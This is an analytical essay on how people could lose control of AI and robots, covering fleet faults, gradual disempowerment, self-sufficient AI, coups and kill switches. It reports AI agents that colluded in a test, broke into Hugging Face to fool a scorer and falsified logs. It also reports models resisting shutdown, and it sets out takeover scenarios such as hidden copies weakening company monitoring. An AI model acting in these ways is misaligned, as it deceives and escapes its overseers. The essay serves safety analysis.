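| Machines repair and build machines | Machines can do every last task at every site | General-purpose robots throughout mining, power and chip production | Essential steps that only people can carry out |
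| A few people seize power with machines that need no soldiers | Nobody else could refuse or stop them | A single command key for a whole force | Approvals held by separate institutions |
| A misaligned AI takes over physical equipment | The AI keeps up a hostile aim for long enough without anyone stopping it | One model that runs both the machines and the software monitoring them | Controllers and monitors that the model cannot alter |

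### The same fault in every machine

Suppose each of the hospital's 200 robots has a 1% chance of breaking down each day, independently of the others. On average two are out of service, and the chance that ten or more are out at once is below one in 20,000. Now suppose the robots never break down separately, but a fault in their shared software has a 1% chance each day of halting them all. The average is still two robots a day, so a manager who looks only at the average would miss the three or four days a year when the hospital has no working robots.

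Companies can catch many shared faults by releasing updates in stages. If a new version makes an arm lurch once every 500 hours and a company installs it on 10,000 robots at once, about 20 arms will lurch in the first hour. If the company starts with 100 robots, it will see about five lurches in the first day and can withdraw the update before the other 9,900 receive it.

A staged release does not catch a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as the one that stalled Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout. It also does not stop an intruder who has the owner's access, because the robots receive what looks like an ordinary command. Requiring a second approver at another site would make such an attack harder.

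Buying from two suppliers helps as well. If the hospital splits its fleet evenly between them and each half has its own 1% daily chance of a shared fault, it loses half its robots on about seven days a year but all of them only about once in 27 years. This works only if the two halves fail independently. If both suppliers build on the same foundation model, both halves may inherit the same mistake.

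A fleet fault can kill many people in an hour, especially if the machines are armed or drive fast. The fault rarely lasts, because batteries run down and engineers can reinstall the old software. It would have lasting effects mainly in a place that could not cope until the engineers finished.

### Forgetting how to work without the machines

The harm from a stopped fleet depends on how long the hospital can go without deliveries and how long people need to take them over. Suppose the wards keep three days of drugs. The hospital needs 20 porters for urgent deliveries, employs four, and can hire and train four more a week. It will take four weeks to reach 20, so for about 25 days some patients will not get urgent drugs on time. If the hospital had already trained 16 of its clerks and cleaners as stand-ins, it would have enough people to take over before the wards ran out.

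People's skills fade when machines do the work, as Bainbridge found in process plants, and the design of a building can make it harder for people to take the work back. If architects connect a new hospital wing to the pharmacy only by a shaft just wide enough for a robot, even a trained porter can't get through.

The shortage of skilled people can also begin before the machines are ready. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A school-leaver who believes robots will soon repair lifts is unlikely to spend four years learning the trade. In ten years the hospital may be short of lift engineers whether or not the robots have arrived.

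A hospital that runs short of porters can borrow some from its neighbours, but not if they have all cut porters to save money too. This fits the account of gradual loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), in which small disruptions weaken a system's resilience until one event triggers a catastrophe. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

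The weak point in this route is the assumption that people could not relearn the work in time. People can learn to carry drugs along a corridor in days, but learning to run a power grid or a chip factory takes far longer, and those who know how have not written all of it down.

### Self-sufficient AI

Machines also still depend on people to build, power and repair them. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asks when that dependence will end. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

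To survive without people, AI systems would need robots that could maintain the power supply and buildings, mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon and then into chips, and find substitutes as materials ran short. Cotra chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

In another essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she grades how automated an industry is. It reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least something without people, and "parity" when removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stop without farmers. Without people, the hospital's robots would keep running for a few hours, until the drawers were empty and a wheel had jammed.

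Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Their debate in Asterisk magazine, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, centers on four practical matters.

Lee thinks robot hands are far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do. In a Google DeepMind test, the same robot was far better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in, which gives her view some support. But screwing in a bulb takes a finer touch, so poor sensors could also explain the difference. Lee concedes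 that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

Lee's argument about repair is stronger. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying. Six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship, which makes small delivery robots for pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown a lot, but they are still not everywhere, which he attributes partly to maintenance costs.

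A more sweeping version of this argument, which Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* relays, fails because robots could repair one another, much as doctors treat other doctors. It holds that robots able to fix every machine would be so complex that still more robots would have to fix them, and so on without end. Still, robots could do without human repairers only if they could do every kind of repair between them. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, since that is usually cheaper than a robot that can do everything. The remaining tasks are also scattered, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work needs that person in Chile.

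Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra would extrapolate from the growth in production, as people do for solar panels. If makers build 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, they will have built about 10 million in ten years and will pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. To reach 100 million in ten years, they would have to double output about every nine months. Cotra's date is easier to reach if a few million robots are enough, but nobody has established how many are needed.

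The last dispute is about tacit knowledge, meaning what workers know but have not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the equipment and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. If she is right, Lee's thought experiment also points to a risk for people. Once AI has learned the trade and the last human experts have retired, humanity would need decades to restart the factories on its own.

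Neither forecast comes from a calculation. The ten-year forecast holds only if software, robot hands, factories and repair all become good enough within the same decade, and Lee's examples of working machines that spread slowly are good reasons to expect at least one of the four to be late. His examples are weaker evidence if AI becomes much better than people at engineering. Cotra thinks such AI might skip humanoids and design tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doubts that this would be quick, and there is little evidence either way.

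They agree that people should watch how many humanoids companies build, what the robots cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra would also like a count of the people AI production still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If that number fell to a few thousand, a hostile AI could keep production going with a small group of people it had won over or coerced.

### The industrial explosion

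Machines that build machines could multiply quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three stages:

- AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces, and physical output rises perhaps tenfold.
- Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories.
- Very small machines build almost anything, and their number doubles in days or weeks.

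The essay estimates that the robot factories would take about a year to double for the first time, though its appendix also gives "a few years". One of its methods starts from American manufacturing, which produces about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment. If factories like these produced only more factories and equipment, the stock would double in roughly two years. The essay shortens this time because robots could work day and night and AI could plan their work better. As robots became cheaper to make, the growth rate would itself double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

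Fast growth in the number of robots would leave people less time to correct mistakes. The committee writing ISO's standard for balancing robots expects to take three years. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be eight times as many by the time the committee finished.

Lee's point about repair is also the best objection to Forethought's estimate, which does not subtract the machines that wear out. Anything that doubles in a year grows at a rate of 0.69 a year. If a robot lasts L years on average and breaks down at random, the real growth rate is

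growth rate = 0.69 − 1 / L

Wear lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to only 14 if robots last ten years, but to 3.6 years if they last two. If they last less than about 17 months, the population shrinks. Good repair makes robots last longer, and replacing a worn motor is cheaper than replacing a whole robot. But explosive growth then depends on repair, which Lee thinks will be the hardest work for machines.

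The slowest part of the supply chain also limits how fast robots can multiply. If a new chip factory takes two years to build, robots that can assemble other robots in a month still have to wait for chips. The final stage has the weakest support, since Forethought bases its estimate of that stage's speed on how fast fruit flies and rats breed. Living things can multiply at such rates, but nobody has built a machine that does.

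### Gradual disempowerment

Employers might be able to do without most human workers long before robots could operate without people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence as a result, even without a machine revolt or a sudden jump in machines' abilities.

Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people's wishes, arguably for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, so they fail if they neglect the people who do it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income and household spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

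If the hospital's porters strike today, the wards run short within days and the managers have to negotiate. With 200 robots doing the porters' work, the managers can wait out the strike. The porters can still vote for politicians who promise to protect their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from automation to spend part of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would lead to more automation and more profit.

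The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than now but have little say over what the economy produces. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because machines outbid them for land, energy and materials. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either.

The strongest objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements for and against AI, divergence between countries, and conflicts that could reverse the trend or abruptly change its course. Beliefs about AI could matter as much as AI itself, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

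Part of this criticism is unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and explain why it might fail, but they do not show that it would. California was able to bar Waymo from its freeways after a handful of incidents because Waymo needed the state's permission and other drivers could still use the roads. Such resistance works while people have an alternative to the machines. It would be much harder if driverless trucks supplied every supermarket and nobody had a truck licence.

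Another objection is that human work may never disappear. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that some jobs would survive even if AI outdid people at all mental and physical work. That would protect some incomes, but workers' influence depends on which jobs survive. The people who restore a city's power have more influence than its musicians, for example, because the city can manage for a month without musicians but not for a week without power repairs.

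### Orders that need fewer people

Soldiers and police officers have the same kind of influence, because a ruler who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs many of them to obey. Suppose a plot needs ten unit commanders, each with a 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose it. The chance that all ten agree is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If software lets two commanders direct the same force, the chance that both agree is 64%. These figures are only illustrative, because real commanders influence one another, but replacing people with machines leaves fewer people who might refuse.

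This could happen without any AI misbehaving. Perfectly obedient machines would make it easier, and they could also help the plotters stay in power. According to Kulveit and colleagues, past regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on people. A regime with robot police and robot factories might survive the same failure.

The premise that the plotters could command most of the machines and nobody could stop them is doubtful. An army has many units with separate commands. Today its machines also need crews to arm, fuel and repair them, and those crews could refuse. A rival service could turn its own machines on the plotters. These obstacles shrink if a government connects all its armed machines to one system for efficiency.

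Designers could restore the possibility of refusal by requiring two separately held keys to deploy armed machines inside the country, one held by the military and the other by a court or parliament. Waiting for the second key could be dangerous in a real emergency. Designers could also have the machines record every order in a log that the commander cannot erase. A supplier could refuse to serve a coup by disabling its military AI systems, but the American memorandum removes this check by prohibiting companies from doing so without the government's approval.

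### The breach of Hugging Face

The remaining route begins with an AI system that acts against the people responsible for it. The best evidence that current systems might do so on a large scale comes from July 2026, when software agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the break-in.

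OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. About 1,200 agents, many of them stuck on such tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Around 700 took part in the attack, although they recognised that it went beyond their task. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

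Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

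The account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

The most relevant finding for anyone running a fleet of robots is that agents meant to be isolated worked together. They recruited agents with different tasks and divided the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. A hospital that expects 200 copies of a model to fail separately could be wrong, because the copies might also work together.

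Physical machines would make such an attack harder. A software agent can try a thousand approaches in an hour and lose nothing when 999 fail, whereas a robot arm makes one attempt at a time, in front of witnesses, and may break. Nothing in the breach suggests that these models could run a mine or repair a power station. But agents that break into a robot company's computers may not need those skills, because they could send commands through the system that staff use and the robots would do the driving and lifting. A speed limit in a separate safety layer would still hold, but a rule stored in the company's database might not.

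The agents' motive is the feature of the breach that applies least to a lasting loss of control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no plan to hold on to power. Much of the activity ended when OpenAI's test runs stopped. To cause a lasting loss of control, an AI would need a goal that persisted after its task ended, or copies that kept restarting one another. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* sets out the usual argument as a chain of premises, including that AI systems will tend to have bad goals and that such systems could take control of the future. The breach supports the idea that agents will pursue a goal in ways their developers forbid, but it provides little evidence about whether they could take and keep control.

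Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that the incident "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group might win over newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually come to run its research, until governments and armies depended on systems the group controlled. The "50%" is an impression, not a measurement. Each later step also requires the company to miss the intruders for much longer than a week, even though it is now looking for them. Robots play no part in her account until the very end.

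### Taking control without robots

An AI that can pay, persuade or threaten people may not need machines of its own. A commenter on an article in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, points out that a person can earn money through remote work and hire others to act in cities he will never visit, and that an AI could do the same. Another notes that workers in an automated warehouse already pick and pack items as a computer directs, so they might not notice if something else took over the computer.

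Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than humans could still come to outnumber people and have more resources, and that they would then have the advantage if they acted together.

Lee answers in the same discussion that large physical projects attract attention. Building a weapons factory requires a permit, and local officials will ask to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport first. This is a good argument against a secret robot army, but it is weaker against an AI that already runs a legitimate company or advises a government, since nobody would find its orders strange.

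*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes between ruling the world, which an AI could come to do without robots if people did its physical work, and continuing to exist without people, which would require robots. Robots therefore matter less for whether a takeover can begin than for whether people can end it, because as long as people keep the AI's power on, they can stop doing so.

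To do so, they have to know whom they are working for. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes every decision and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, but hopes people would not put up with it. Forethought's first stage uses almost the same equipment for an ordinary commercial purpose. A worker who has followed helpful instructions for five years may not notice when the purpose of those instructions changes. Employers could reduce this danger by telling workers what each job is for and giving them the phone number of the person responsible for it.

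### Keeping repairs for people

If machines need people mainly for repairs, people could decide to keep it that way. A reader of Lee's article proposes banning robots dexterous enough to mend power lines or replace failed servers, so that computers still need people to maintain them. Another suggests allowing repair robots but banning controlling them over the internet and requiring one on-site operator for up to ten robots.

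A rule like this would protect people against an AI that tried to do without them. Cotra writes that if only people built and maintained power plants, AI systems might struggle to keep the grid running after everyone had died, though they might find a creative solution. The rule would also slow an industrial explosion to the speed at which people can learn trades, and it would preserve the skills and bargaining power that people would otherwise lose through gradual disempowerment. Technicians could halt a coup by refusing to service the plotters' drones. However, the rule would do little against an AI that hired the technicians it needed.

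The burden of the rule depends on how much work it covers. If each of the hospital's 200 robots needs two hours of repair a week, that is 400 hours, or ten full-time technicians, which a hospital can probably afford. If the rule covered every mine, factory and power line, it would require millions of workers and keep people in dangerous jobs that machines could do. A country can adopt the rule and also work on aligning AI with human wishes, and the rule is most valuable if alignment fails. Another commenter on the article objects to giving up so much productivity and would rather put the effort into alignment.

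Enforcing the ban is harder. Its supporters argue that inspectors could recognise a dexterous robot more easily than a hidden wireless link. This is true if Lee is right that hands are the main obstacle, because inspectors can examine hands. But if the main obstacle is software, as Cotra argues, an update could turn a permitted robot into a forbidden one.

Rivals would also have strong reasons to cheat. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production, and Forethought expects states to compete for the military technology that robot factories would make possible. A country whose robots doubled every year would have 32 times as many after five years. The reader who proposed the ban thinks law-abiding countries could destroy such machines with large, clumsy robots, but not if they were outnumbered by that much. A worldwide ban would therefore need inspections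 that rivals accepted, and they have failed to agree even on a treaty about weapons that choose their own targets.

A narrower, more practical rule would have a government reserve a few essential steps for people, such as restarting the power grid after a blackout, and pay enough of them to stay in practice. The government would benefit even if no other country did the same, because it would also need these people after a storm or a cyberattack. Similarly, the hospital could allow only its technicians to replace the robots' batteries. If the technicians walked out, the robots would stop as their batteries wore out. But if the technicians take their work orders from the software that runs the robots, they may keep the robots running without ever deciding to.

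## How the public and experts have described the danger

In Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", people keep dangerous machines running without ever deciding to. Later writers attributed the danger to the speed of machines, competition between their owners, or machines' ability to copy themselves. Each cause calls for different safeguards.

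### Workers who rebel

In the play, a factory sells artificial workers made of something like flesh, and they come to outnumber people by a thousand to one. Their leader, Radius, announces, "I want to be master over people," and the workers later kill everyone except a builder who works with his hands.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the characters disagree about why the robots revolted. A scientist confesses that he secretly made some robots more irritable and more human. The company's business manager calculates that only about one robot in a million was changed this way. He blames the number sold, saying, "It's the demand that controls the output." Buyers had also armed the robots, first against rebelling workers and then as soldiers. Universities asked for limits on production, but the shareholders refused and governments wanted bigger armies.

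The factory has a rule to destroy any robot that has a violent fit. The manager's wife, Helena, pities Radius and gets him exempted, and he goes on to lead the attack. The managers also hold the only instructions for making robots, and they expect to use them to bargain if the robots revolt. Helena burns the instructions because she wants production to end. The robots kill nearly everyone anyway, then discover that they cannot make more robots. Eight million of them die in a year, and the rest expect to die out within twenty years.

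In Cotra's terms, these robots rebelled before they were self-sufficient. The managers thought they were safe because the robots depended on people, but that dependence could protect the managers only if the robots understood it and acted on it. Similarly, reserving power-plant repairs for people may let them stop a hostile AI, but it won't deter an AI that overestimates what it can do alone.

### Machines too fast to correct

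The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, described how machines could be dangerous without hating anyone. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people can always criticise what a machine does, but their criticism may come long after it could have helped. For example, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it.

Wiener compared acting without timely information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he falls because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. A person who has a working stop button but no timely information has the same problem. In the Tempe crash, the operator had a working brake pedal but looked up about one second before impact.

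Learning made the problem worse. Wiener reported that some checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training and play, and that their designers no longer understood many of the steps the programs used to choose moves. He worried about armies training similar machines on war games. If the rules of the game did not match what a country wanted, a machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

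Wiener wrote that if people cannot intervene in time, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The owner has enough time to stop the factory but no useful information about his stock, so a monthly count would save him however fast the machines run.

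Wiener also noted that problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited for answers from people who could not keep up. His account fits the accidents with driverless cars better than the other early warnings do. But it explains how people lose control for a moment better than why they might never get it back.

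### Competition between owners

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University in England, argued in his 1997 book *March of the Machines* that companies automate to save money and that arms races push armies towards more autonomous weapons. Warwick accepted that an army could switch off dangerous machines, but said it might leave them running because "switching our side's machines off would leave us very vulnerable". Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants* reports that he made the same argument about the internet and the computers that run the stock market.

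Warwick's forecasts damaged his case. He wrote of human farms run by machines, and according to his book's 1997 cover text, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years. One reviewer, John Durant, asked why Warwick continued his research if he believed that robots would take over. Two other critics replied that people could use some machines to fight any that turned against them. This works only if the defending machines do not share the fault, which is uncertain when many of them run the same model.

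His point about switching machines off does not depend on the forecasts. A simple drone with faulty software can still be useful in battle, so its owner has a reason to keep it flying. The American memorandum that stops companies from disabling military AI without the government's approval is based on similar reasoning.

### Machines that copy themselves

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried most about robots, genetically engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that a bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". He thought small groups would be able to build them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require.

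This has not happened with robots, because copying one from raw materials takes mines and chip factories as well as knowledge. Joy's distinction between computers and the physical world is also less clear now. He thought that uncontrolled copying on a network would at worst disable a machine or a network. Networks now send commands to cars, drones and warehouse robots, so a program that spreads through them could do physical damage without building anything.

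Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people could not afford the necessities of life. Kulveit and colleagues later used the term absolute disempowerment for almost the same outcome. Joy quoted Theodore Kaczynski too, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski predicted that people would drift into relying on machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called his actions criminally insane but saw some merit in this argument.

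When Joy took these worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because a hospital that gets used to having no porters is less able to manage when its robots stop.

### Hostile robots and indifferent systems

Fictional robots usually want something that sets them against people, such as freedom or revenge. Many researchers worry instead about a system with no feelings towards people, which does harm while pursuing a poorly chosen goal. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

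Suppose a robot scores one point for each gram of dust it collects, and a ward has 100 grams of dust on its floor. A robot that cleans the floor once scores 100. A robot that dumps and collects the same dust every ten minutes scores 4,800 over an eight-hour shift, though the floor is dirty for much of that time. A better score would measure how clean the floor is.

The physicist Stephen Hawking said that the real risk from AI was competence rather than malice. He compared people to ants whose hill stands where someone with nothing against ants wants to build a hydroelectric dam.

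Some researchers dislike pictures of humanoid robots with guns. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has complained that the *Terminator* films do not fit how people build AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of a "good story bias" towards scenarios that make a good plot. A film needs an enemy that the hero can fight, but a capable system with hostile aims might not need an army of androids. The robotaxis that delayed firefighters in San Francisco were not humanoid and had no hostile aims, so a person watching for signs of rebellion would have missed the problem.

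A machine's body still matters. When robots ran fixed programs inside cages, people could treat AI as a software problem and robots as a factory safety problem. Developers now use the same kinds of model to write programs and to move robots' arms and legs. A humanoid robot can use the same doors, stairs and tools as people, and it can injure someone by falling on them. Whether AI systems could operate without people also depends partly on what robots can repair. The film image of robots is misleading because it shows machines that hate people and suggests that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious.

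The table compares what each account of the danger would lead a designer to ask.

| Account | Question it raises for a designer | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion (Čapek) | Who may exempt a machine from a rule for shutting it down? | Harm from machines that obey |
| Speed (Wiener) | How much time and information will a person have? | Why people might not recover afterwards |
| Competition (Warwick) | What does it cost the owner to switch the machine off? | Ordinary faults, such as a blocked sensor |
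| Copying (Joy) | Which parts and repairs still need people? | One bad update to a fleet of fixed size |
| A poorly chosen goal (Russell and colleagues) | Does the score measure what people want? | People who deliberately choose a harmful goal |

The last row matters because a ruler who orders armed machines to fire on protesters has made no mistake in stating the goal.

### How expert opinion has moved

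In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of the field. AAAI asked the panel, among other things, to respond to concerns about losing human control of intelligent machines. Its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, after several months of discussion by email and phone.

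In the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) write that the panel was sceptical overall about both a large-scale loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One group of panelists suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, and complained that futurists and novelists overlooked nearer problems. Even so, the panelists wanted more research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do. They also discussed smoother handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and the possibility that criminals would use AI to improve malware.

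Horvitz and Selman give no probabilities and few of the arguments behind the panel's scepticism. They mention that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to fear a sudden loss of control, but faster progress would be a good reason for them to reconsider.

Russell and colleagues presented their research agenda as a continuation of the panel's work, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it. The argument had shifted from whether disaster was likely to whether it was likely enough to justify research. Russell and colleagues compared this research to home insurance, which people buy although few homes burn down. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.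 The letter shows wide support for safety research, but people could sign it without taking a view on how likely a loss of control was.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other participants were asked a version of the question that named people's inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. A disaster from one cause cannot be likelier than the same disaster from any cause, so these figures are rough impressions. They still show that many researchers no longer regarded the danger as negligible.

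In 2026 a panel of 40 independent experts advising the United Nations warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would stay under human control. It also found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. The warning is logically compatible with the AAAI panel's view, though it sounds like a reversal, because losing control of AI, like an airliner crash, can be unlikely without being ruled out. The larger change is in the evidence, since the AAAI panel in 2009 had no experiments in which a model blocked its own shutdown.

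### Roboticists who doubt the scenarios

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, has long argued that fears of a robot takeover are misplaced. In 2014 he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. His main reason was that people see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the general ability a person would need to do it. A program that labels a photograph of people playing frisbee may be unable to answer whether a person can eat a frisbee.

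Brooks added in a 2017 essay that film plots change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it is. He argued that in practice people would meet less capable and less dangerous machines first and would adapt to them. He also expected machines to spread slowly, because they are expensive and owners keep them for years. In 2025 he doubted that humanoids would learn to use their hands well from videos, which contain no record of touch. He advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot because it could fall on them.

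The evidence on robots' hands and falls supports Brooks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* also lists interaction with the physical world among the recognised limits of current AI models. Brooks's first argument is weaker than it was in 2014, because a single foundation model can now describe a room, plan a task and direct a robot.

Brooks's argument about early warnings depends on people acting on them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed how it monitors its agents, as he would expect. But Cruise kept its driverless fleet running for more than three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. Also, although expensive machines may spread slowly, a software update could reach all of them in one night.

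### What people say about robots

The European Union has surveyed attitudes to robots several times, interviewing roughly 27,000 people each time. The share with a generally positive view of robots was 70% in 2012 and 64% in 2014. It was 61% in 2017, but the question that year covered "robots and artificial intelligence", so the new wording may explain some of the last drop. In spring 2024, the question was narrower, and just over 60% had a positive view of robots and AI at work.

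Most of those people also wanted limits. The share who agreed that robots need careful management barely changed, from 91% in 2012 to 88% in 2017, even as enthusiasm fell. In 2012, 60% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and disabled people. These answers don't show that Europeans expected robots to rebel.

Surveys can use "control" in a more everyday sense than AI researchers do. In the Pew Research Center's American surveys in 2024, 55% of adults and 57% of AI experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Somebody could want more choice of this kind without believing that machines will ever keep running when told to switch off. The answer fits the broader definition of control as being able to set and reach one's own goals.

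### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of frightening people with science fiction. According to the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre, an expert on military autonomy, has wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if nobody had made the *Terminator* films.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter oversaw a 2013 American survey in which 55% of people opposed autonomous weapons, including 39% who strongly opposed them, and nearly 20% were unsure. Opposition was higher among the more educated and those who followed the news most. Carpenter wrote that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not change when the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

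In a further experiment, published in 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. The researchers also asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen, before the weapons questions for half the sample and after them for the rest. Neither the label nor the order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, according to their summary on the politics website Good Authority. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first.

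The researchers conclude that most people's fears are about the weapons themselves, but the experiment only partly supports this. With 500 people in each half, it could easily have missed a difference of five or six percentage points. The researchers also did not choose who watched the films, so people who already distrusted machines may simply enjoy stories about them. Almost everyone already knows the Terminator, too, and a label cannot add much to an image that people already have. The experiment does show that campaigners' choice of words is a poor explanation for widespread opposition.

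People's opinions of an autonomous weapon may depend more on its details than on its name. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* notes that ordinary surveys often find opposition, whereas American experiments find that support depends on the circumstances. Many of those experiments describe "terrorist" targets, which may raise approval. A single question about "autonomous weapons" also covers very different designs, and a person can reasonably oppose a drone that hunts people in a city but accept a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

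### The off switch in the news

In 2026 reporters began to write about emergency stops for AI as products that companies were building. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes President Trump, who described the idea as having "a little gear" to use on a robot he didn't like. The article explains that no such button exists. An advanced AI system runs on many computers, so companies combine software that detects bad behaviour with ways to cut off the resources an agent needs.

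OpenAI uses one AI system to read the written reasoning of others and alert staff to danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a sensible default because staff who are still unsure must pause. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company tested the system on an attack it had already studied, and the test doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms.

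Autonomous machines can do a lot in half an hour. The agents in that breach exchanged an average of over 200 messages and files every 30 minutes, and a hospital robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 2.7 kilometres in that time.

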